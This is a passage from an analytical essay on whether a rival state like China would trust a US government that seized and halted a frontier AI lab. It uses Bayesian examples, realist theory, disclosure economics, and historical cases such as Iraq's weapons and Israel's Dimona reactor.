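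*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes other Chinese experts who said that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse to stop it share the aim of containing China. In the terms used for a seizure, these experts give a halt a likelihood ratio of about one. They would expect both calls for restraint and refusals of it from a hostile United States, so neither would change their estimate of its motives.

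Nearly all of these statements date from September, before Anthropic announced its six-week delay, and respond to an essay. They are also public statements by a government and its newspapers shortly before a summit, so Beijing too could make them without believing them. It had a reason to dismiss American fears whatever its intelligence services believed, because agreeing with Amodei would have strengthened his case for export controls.

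Chinese conduct was less hostile than the commentary. China's technical standards body, working with the internet regulator, acknowledges that AI could go beyond human control. China Daily welcomed a planned dialogue with the United States on AI safety in the same article that attacked the companies. In September, Xi Jinping proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, which would spread AI rather than slow it.

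By early December, there were no reports of a Chinese lab pausing in response to the American companies. This is weak evidence about whether the Chinese believed them. A lab that is 6 to 12 months behind has a strong reason to keep going when the leader slows down, and the more sincere it thinks the slowdown is, the more likely it will think it is to catch up.

### Companies as part of the state

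American commentators mostly debated what Anthropic wanted, while many Chinese commentators asked what the United States wanted. This difference predates the 2026 pauses. Xiao found that Chinese military researchers already saw DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest use that finding to argue that a rival may believe a company and its government are close even when they are not. The finding concerns what military researchers thought about one company some years ago, so it can't show what China's leaders think now. But it fits more recent Chinese writing about Anthropic. A Fudan University research centre describes the company's July 2025 contract with the Department of Defense and its work on classified networks. It regards Anthropic's two red lines, which forbid the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, as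 the core of a "carefully constructed protective layer" around deep military ties.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over such limits is evidence against that view. Officials would hardly have fought limits that did not affect what they could do. But the dispute would make a later seizure look worse. If the Pentagon took over a company that had refused some military uses of its models, a Chinese analyst would have good reason to think it wanted to remove the limits. The analyst might also recall that a senior Pentagon official threatened in October to use export controls against uncooperative AI companies.

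A rival that already regards the labs as arms of the state would find a takeover less surprising than Americans would. It might also give Washington no credit for the companies' earlier pauses, or treat the president's statements as the true explanation for them. Not every Chinese analyst sees the labs this way. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research in Shenzhen, thinks money is at least part of the motive for talk of a Chinese threat. He says such talk serves American geopolitical competition, but also raises AI companies' valuations by making them look like "strategic infrastructure."

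### What Washington was doing meanwhile

President Trump's statements in September suggested that the United States was not slowing down. On 14 September he said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times. Later that month he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 29 September he signed an accord with six technology companies that advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but it was voluntary.

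In September the two governments nevertheless agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. On the first day of a seizure, an American official could use it to tell Beijing which data centres were about to shut down, and Chinese satellites could check within days whether they had cooled. Beijing would learn little from what the official said about motives, because the official could say the same thing whether or not it was true.

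On 16 November the Commerce Department issued rules that limit remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times (2026). He Weiwen, a Chinese trade expert, told the newspaper that the new rules were a source of friction that the two sides had to manage.

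A Chinese official could see these events in an unflattering light. In September Amodei asked for a slower pace at home and tighter limits on China, including on remote access. Two months later, Washington had tightened the limits on remote access with a binding rule, while slowing down was still up to each company. The rule may have had nothing to do with Amodei's essay, but an observer in Beijing would see the same result either way.

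Amodei can be sincere in combining these policies. A country that slows down gives up part of its lead, which is less risky if its rival cannot catch up in the meantime. For the rival, though, the gap matters more than either side's speed. Suppose the American lead is nine months. If American labs lose six weeks to a pause and Chinese labs lose three months to new chip rules, the lead grows to more than ten months. China would be worse off even though the American labs had made a real sacrifice.

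The same reasoning would apply to a government that had seized a lab and stopped it. In an earlier example, a public halt had a likelihood ratio of three and raised a rival's trust from 30% to 56%. Suppose half of safety governments would tighten chip controls at the same time, to keep the rival from overtaking them, and 90% of racing governments would too. These figures are invented and assume that both types of government decide on chip controls separately from the halt.

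| What the rival sees | Combined likelihood ratio | Trust after starting at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A halt, with chip policy unknown | 3 | 56% |
| A halt and tighter chip controls | 1.7 | 42% |
| A halt and no new chip controls | 15 | 87% |

On these numbers, the rival would learn more from the chip rules being left alone than from the halt itself. It could also easily check whether the rules had changed, because companies have to know them to follow them. Leaving the rules alone would be risky for the government, since the rival could use the chips to build the kind of system the seizure was meant to prevent. The government could reduce that risk by announcing that the rules would stay the same for as long as the rival accepted a compute cap of its own.

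## Whether secret or ambiguous control is read as a race

People often say that if a government took over an AI lab in secret, or left outsiders unsure who was in charge, a rival would assume the worst. This could mean that the rival would believe the government was racing, or that it would be unsure but act as if the government were racing, because a mistake would be so dangerous. New evidence can correct a mistaken belief, but it may not sway a rival that has decided to take no chances.

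The journalist Ron Suskind reports an American example in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). When Vice President Dick Cheney heard in late 2001 that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, he said that if there was even a 1% chance of this, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

### The case for assuming the worst

Scholars known as offensive realists hold that states compete for power because no higher authority protects them from one another. According to Yoder and Haynes, the school's main claim is that a state must behave as if it were certain that others are hostile, however unlikely hostility may be.

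Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions. He explains why in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Even in a democracy, only a handful of officials know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Great powers rarely disarm much, because doing so would leave them exposed. Aggressive states try to look peaceful so that their victims relax, while peaceful states may hide their plans or look aggressive to deter attackers. Even if a rival learned a state's present intentions, new leaders could change them.

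Rosato also separates a state's goals from its intentions. A state that wants only to be safe may try to become safe by eliminating its rivals. A government that seized a lab out of fear of AI might likewise conclude that nobody is safe until every other country stops too, and use its lead to force them to stop. A rival could therefore fully believe that the motive was safety and still feel threatened.

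Mearsheimer (2011), in *Realists as Idealists*, doubts that states can meaningfully signal their intentions, but argues that, even setting this doubt aside, a careful state may need to act aggressively. Some states are reckless and harder to deter because they may start wars they are likely to lose, and a threatened state's allies may not arrive in time. He concludes that the careful state should become as powerful as it can and seriously consider preventive war against a rising power that might one day foolishly try to dominate. He admits that this could make reckless states feel more threatened and respond more aggressively.

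### Why uncertainty need not lead to attack

Brooks (1997), in *Dueling Realisms*, identifies three reasons behind worst-case reasoning: war can be catastrophic, no state can be completely sure of another's intentions, and a state's own defences are its only real protection. He accepts that all three might be true but denies that they force a rational state to plan for the worst. Preparing for every danger is expensive, so a state may sensibly leave itself slightly exposed when an attack is unlikely. Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s both put their economies ahead of maximum protection against short-term military rivals. Brooks argues that the worst-case theory rests on an unstated assumption that leaders are highly fearful.

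A rival that attacks out of such fear can lose more than it would by waiting. With the earlier invented losses of 10 for an attack and 100 for domination, a 1% chance of a race means the rival loses 1 on average if it waits and 10 if it attacks.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) answered Rosato with *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*, in the journal that published his article. Glaser had already complained, in an essay for George Washington University (2012), that the pessimists overlook how cooperation can reduce fear. Kydd's reply follows from his reassurance game. If a state takes a step that a hostile state would refuse to take, a rational observer cannot keep assuming the worst about it. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as a theory of rational states but might still describe real people, who may discount credible signals, as some of their players did.

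The disagreement matters less as the stakes rise. If domination would be a thousand times as bad for a rival as the consequences of attacking, even a rival that carefully weighed the odds should attack once the chance of a race passed 0.1%. Cheney's rule would hardly lead it to attack sooner. But attacking a nuclear power could end in nuclear war, and a government trying to avoid the worst outcome would still have to decide whether that or domination was worse.

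Patell and Guest suggest that decisive AI may make rivals more likely to assume that a government will seek power, because no official has ever held as much power as a decisive advantage would bring. They also note that a rival might expect to catch up eventually, in which case it would need to trust the other government only until then.

### When silence counts as evidence

A result in economics suggests that the rival should also learn something from secrecy itself. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument about sellers who can prove how good their product is.

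Suppose every seller of a used car has a mechanic's report that scores the car from 0 to 100, and the scores are evenly spread. If buyers assume that a car is average when its seller doesn't show the report, every seller with a score above 50 will show it. Buyers then infer that the remaining cars average 25, so sellers with scores between 25 and 50 show their reports too. This continues until only the sellers of the very worst cars withhold their reports, and buyers assume that any car with a withheld report is one of them. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) discusses similar problems in everyday markets, such as a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace is cheap to run.

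Like the seller of a good car, a government that had seized a lab to stop it would prove its motive if it could do so easily. A rival that heard nothing should therefore conclude that the government was racing. This reasoning can hold even with some secrecy. Escudé (2026), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, studies a sender who gathers evidence covertly and has limited scope to misreport it. In the model, the receiver is as sceptical as possible of the sender's claims and ends up learning everything the sender found.

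But the argument holds only if the seller cannot forge the report, the seller loses nothing by showing it, and buyers know that every seller has one. The last two conditions could easily fail for a seized lab.

Proof may require inspections, which can leak secrets. The safety government in the earlier example, which expected to lose 5 from the risk of an attack, should accept leaks worth up to 5 to remove that risk. If the only convincing proof would leak secrets worth 8, it should say nothing.

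Security officers would also probably forbid disclosure whether the government seized the lab to stop it or to win a race. And the rival may not know what the government is able to disclose. Perhaps nobody kept proper logs, or the equipment for checking chips without exposing code is not ready. Since the government may have nothing it can show, the rival cannot treat silence as an admission of racing.

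A government that had sincerely halted its lab might still want a third country to think that the work was going on. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a similar incentive for a small country that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse inspections. Leaving a big power unsure substitutes for having the weapons, so the small country has less reason to build them, but the big power knows less and can make serious mistakes.

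### How much trust silence removes

The effect of silence on the rival's trust depends almost entirely on how often a sincere government would stay silent. In an invented example, again with 1,000 seizures, the rival believes that 30% are sincere and that 95% of racing governments would disclose nothing.

| Share of safety governments that would stay silent | Silent safety seizures | Silent race seizures | Trust after silence |
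|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, because proof is cheap | 120 | 665 | 15% |
| 65%, because the rival cannot tell whether proof is cheap | 195 | 665 | 23% |
| 90%, because both types need secrecy | 270 | 665 | 29% |

If a state could easily prove that it seized the lab to stop it, its silence halves the rival's trust. But if a state would need secrecy whether it meant to stop the lab or to win a race, silence barely changes the rival's opinion.

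That may not help the silent government. At 29% trust, the rival still puts the chance of a race at 71%, far above the 10% at which an attack became worthwhile in the earlier example. It would attack without treating the secrecy as evidence of a race, because nobody had given it a reason not to.

Silence matters most to a rival that was already nearly reassured. A rival that began with 92% trust would stay near 92% and wait if it thought both types needed secrecy. If it thought proof was easy to provide, silence would lower its trust to about 83%, and it would attack.

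A government could move from the bottom row of the table to the top as time passes. On the second day of a takeover, hardly any government would have prepared evidence for a foreign power, so silence would be normal. After six months, it could have sealed some chips and invited someone to inspect them. If it still said nothing, the rival would have a much better reason to treat that silence as evidence of a race.

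### The fission papers that stopped appearing

The best-known inference from scientists' silence was correct. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split without anything hitting them. They published a short note in an American journal and expected foreign physicists to respond. Germany invaded the Soviet Union the following year, and Flyorov joined the air force.

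Early in 1942 Flyorov's unit was near Voronezh, where the university had evacuated its staff but left its library. He looked through the foreign journals for replies to his discovery and found none. He noticed that the leading American and British specialists had stopped publishing on fission, which two years earlier had been one of the busiest subjects in physics. He concluded that their governments had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

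He was right. American physicists had begun holding back fission papers in 1940, and by the time of his letter Roosevelt had approved a full effort to build the bomb. Historians are less sure that the letter changed Soviet policy, because spies had already sent Moscow reports on the British project. Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume that September, and the programme stayed small until 1945.

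Flyorov had unusually good evidence. He knew how many papers the field normally produced and who wrote them, so he could see that publication had stopped. But many of those physicists might have gone to work on radar, as a good number of their colleagues did. And from the missing papers he could infer only that a secret project existed, not that the Americans feared a German bomb.

An analyst could look for a covert takeover of an AI lab by watching for a drop in its published papers. The leading labs already keep many of their methods secret, so a further drop would stand out less than the disappearance of fission research did. If a lab did stop publishing, the analyst would have reason to suspect that the state had seized it, but little evidence of whether the aim was to stop the lab or to win a race, since either kind of seizure would probably end publication.

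### The weapons Iraq could not prove it had destroyed

Iraq had the opposite problem. It really had given something up, and could not show it.

After the Gulf War, a United Nations Security Council resolution of April 1991 gave Iraq 15 days to declare its chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, and required it to surrender them for destruction under international supervision. Iraq declared some and hid the rest. Inspectors were more intrusive than Iraq's leaders had expected, and in the summer of 1991 Iraqi officials secretly destroyed much of what they had hidden. Destroying it without inspectors or adequate records also broke the resolution.

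In March 1992, Iraq admitted to destroying missiles and chemical weapons in this way. Until 1995, it denied ever having made biological weapons. In August of that year, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all of these weapons. His statement was true, but it could not settle the matter because Iraq had lied so often by then.

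How much the inspectors could reconstruct depended on what the destruction had left behind. Destroyed missiles leave engines and other metal parts. By January 1999 the UN inspectors had accounted for 817 of the 819 long-range missiles that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union, and had found remains of 83 of the 85 that it said it had destroyed in secret. Anthrax was much harder to account for. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres and poured it away in 1991, but the inspectors thought Iraq could have made about three times as much. Soil tests could show that someone had dumped anthrax at a site, but any estimate of the quantity would have been open to dispute.

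In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief weapons inspector, told the Security Council that Iraq had "on the whole cooperated rather well". MERIP's *A case for concern not a case for war* (2003) stressed his remark that the inspectors' reports did not claim that Iraq still had banned weapons. Blix had added that the reports did not rule this out, and that Iraq had given no convincing evidence that it had destroyed the anthrax. The United States and its allies invaded in March.

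The Duelfer report, which the American-led Iraq Survey Group published in 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not started making them again. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons, but the group could not fully document this, even with the country under occupation and many of the responsible officials in custody. The report found that Saddam had wanted to satisfy the United Nations enough to end sanctions while leaving Iran unsure whether he still had such weapons. Some of his generals were shocked to learn, a few months before the invasion, that Iraq had none to defend itself with.

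Saddam therefore stayed silent because he wanted one neighbour to stay afraid, was protecting his security services, and had no proof to offer about the anthrax. Using a disclosure argument to treat his silence as an admission would have led to the wrong conclusion. But better records might not have prevented the war, because Washington had other reasons to want Saddam gone. France, Germany and Russia saw the same gaps in the evidence and wanted the inspections to continue.

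Model weights are more like the anthrax than the missiles, because nothing remains to count if a government deletes them in private. Even a government that did this in good faith could find a year later that it had destroyed the only evidence of what it had done.

### Israel's undeclared bomb

Ambiguity about dangerous weapons does not always bring an attack. Israel began building a reactor at Dimona in the late 1950s with French help, and the United States found out in 1960. American scientists visited the site during the 1960s, but the Israelis hid the underground plutonium separation plant from them. According to Avner Cohen's *Israel and the Bomb* (1998), President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding in 1969 that Israel would not test or announce a weapon and Washington would stop pressing it about the reactor. Israel has never officially confirmed that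 it has nuclear weapons, though a former technician, Mordechai Vanunu, gave photographs of the plant to a British newspaper in 1986.

*Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar about their model, calls Israel a particular puzzle. Most people think it has the weapons, and a country that wants to deter its enemies would normally say so.

Egypt's leaders came to believe that Israel probably had nuclear weapons, but they did not act on the worst case. President Gamal Abdel Nasser threatened in 1960 to go to war rather than let Israel get the bomb. Egyptian aircraft flew over Israel's reactor at Dimona in May 1967, but Egypt never bombed it. By 1973, Egyptian and Syrian leaders had good reason to think Israel was nuclear-armed, yet they went to war to recover land it had occupied. Egypt later ratified the treaty that bars it from having nuclear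 weapons.

Waiting was tolerable for several reasons. Israel had an obvious defensive reason to want a bomb, and a few bombs would not let it conquer its neighbours. An attack on Dimona would have been difficult and might have provoked the use of the weapons it was meant to prevent. Israel's official silence also helped, because an announcement or a test would have pushed Arab governments to respond in public.

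Iraq was an easier target. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor before it had started up, suspecting that it was part of a weapons programme. In 2003 American leaders expected to defeat Iraq quickly and feared that it would be more dangerous later.

A seized American lab would share features of both cases. Its owner could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which would make a rival far more cautious than the Americans were about Iraq. But a rival that expected AI to give its owner a decisive advantage would feel pressure to act before the work was finished, because it would not think it could live with the result, whereas Egypt was able to live next to a nuclear-armed Israel for decades. Ambiguity would also be less useful to a great power than to the small country in Baliga and Sjöström's model, since a great power already has other ways to deter an attack.

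### Telling only the rival

A government that could not tell the world it had halted the lab's work might still tell the one state most likely to attack. It could give that state's intelligence service the locations of the idle chips, the power records and the names of the staff it had dismissed, and let a few officers visit. Other countries would learn nothing about its methods, and those it wanted to deter would remain unsure whether the work had stopped. Saddam would have needed a similar way to reassure Washington without informing Iran.

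Private messages can carry real information even though no voters hear them. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager discusses an exchange from 1876, when Russia asked whether Germany would stay neutral in a war with Austria-Hungary. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, answered privately that Germany could not stand by while Austria-Hungary was ruined. From then on, Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary. Trager argues that a state often has good reason not to give such a warning unless it means it.

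His argument does not carry over easily to a halted lab. Bismarck's message was unwelcome, and sending it risked damaging Germany's relations with Russia, so the Russians had reason to think he meant it. "We have stopped" is welcome news and carries no risk for the sender, so a private assurance would need evidence with it. Private talks could help arrange that evidence, though. Baliga and Sjöström find that even messages that carry no risk for the sender can bring about inspections when they are most valuable to the worried country.

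The Cuban missile crisis shows how easily a state can disown such an assurance. In October 1962 Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept the arrangement secret. When Nikita Khrushchev put the arrangement in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back. American officials denied for years that there had been a deal. The United States did remove the missiles by the following April, but if it had not, Khrushchev would have had no document to show anyone.

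He could at least see whether the missiles left. A rival given a private tour of a data centre would need more private visits to keep checking, and it couldn't complain publicly if they stopped. A new president could deny that the previous one had promised anything, or might never hear about the promise. The rival could also deny the exchange. If it wanted to attack anyway, it could claim that nobody had shown it any evidence, and the government that had halted its work would have no witnesses.

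### When a covert takeover leaks

A covert takeover would probably not stay secret for long, because hundreds of people at a large lab would notice new managers, new rules and cancelled projects. The rival's intelligence service might find out well before the newspapers did.

That could be the more dangerous period. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, survey models of how conflicts start and end, and find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation while private ones lead to conflict. If spies told the rival's leaders about a secret takeover and the leaders kept it to themselves, the government would not know to correct their impression. A press report would be embarrassing, but the government would at least know what the rival had learned.

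Once the takeover became known, the rival would ask why the government had hidden it. Secrecy greatly helps a government that wants to win a race, but it keeps one that wants to stop the lab from reassuring anyone. A government that wants to stop the lab might still hide the takeover because it fears panic, theft, or a rush by other developers to overtake the lab. Suppose the rival thinks that 10% of governments trying to stop a lab would act in secret, compared with 50% of those trying to win a race. If it had seen a 30% chance that the government wanted to stop the lab, learning of the concealment would lower that to 8%.

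In the earlier example, a public halt and sealed chips raised the rival's trust from 30% to 94%, and it waited. If the takeover had been kept secret and then leaked, the same two signals would raise trust only to about 76%, and the rival would attack. If the rival thought that 30% of governments acting for safety would also have kept the takeover secret, the signals would raise its trust to just over 90%, barely enough to make it wait. Whether the rival attacked could then depend on whether its analysts could think of an innocent reason for the secrecy.

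A leaked internal order to stop training, dated months before the leak and addressed to engineers, would be better evidence than anything officials said afterwards, because whoever wrote it did not expect a foreign government to see it. The rival would still have to consider that someone might have planted it, as the FBI and the US Army planted reports that contradicted Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons.

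A government that felt it had to act in secret could prepare for a leak on the first day by giving a neutral country a sealed copy of the order and the lab's records, or by publishing a cryptographic commitment to them that revealed nothing at the time. When the takeover leaked, the government could reveal the documents to prove that it had ordered the halt before the leak, but it could not prove that it hadn't sent a different order to another lab.
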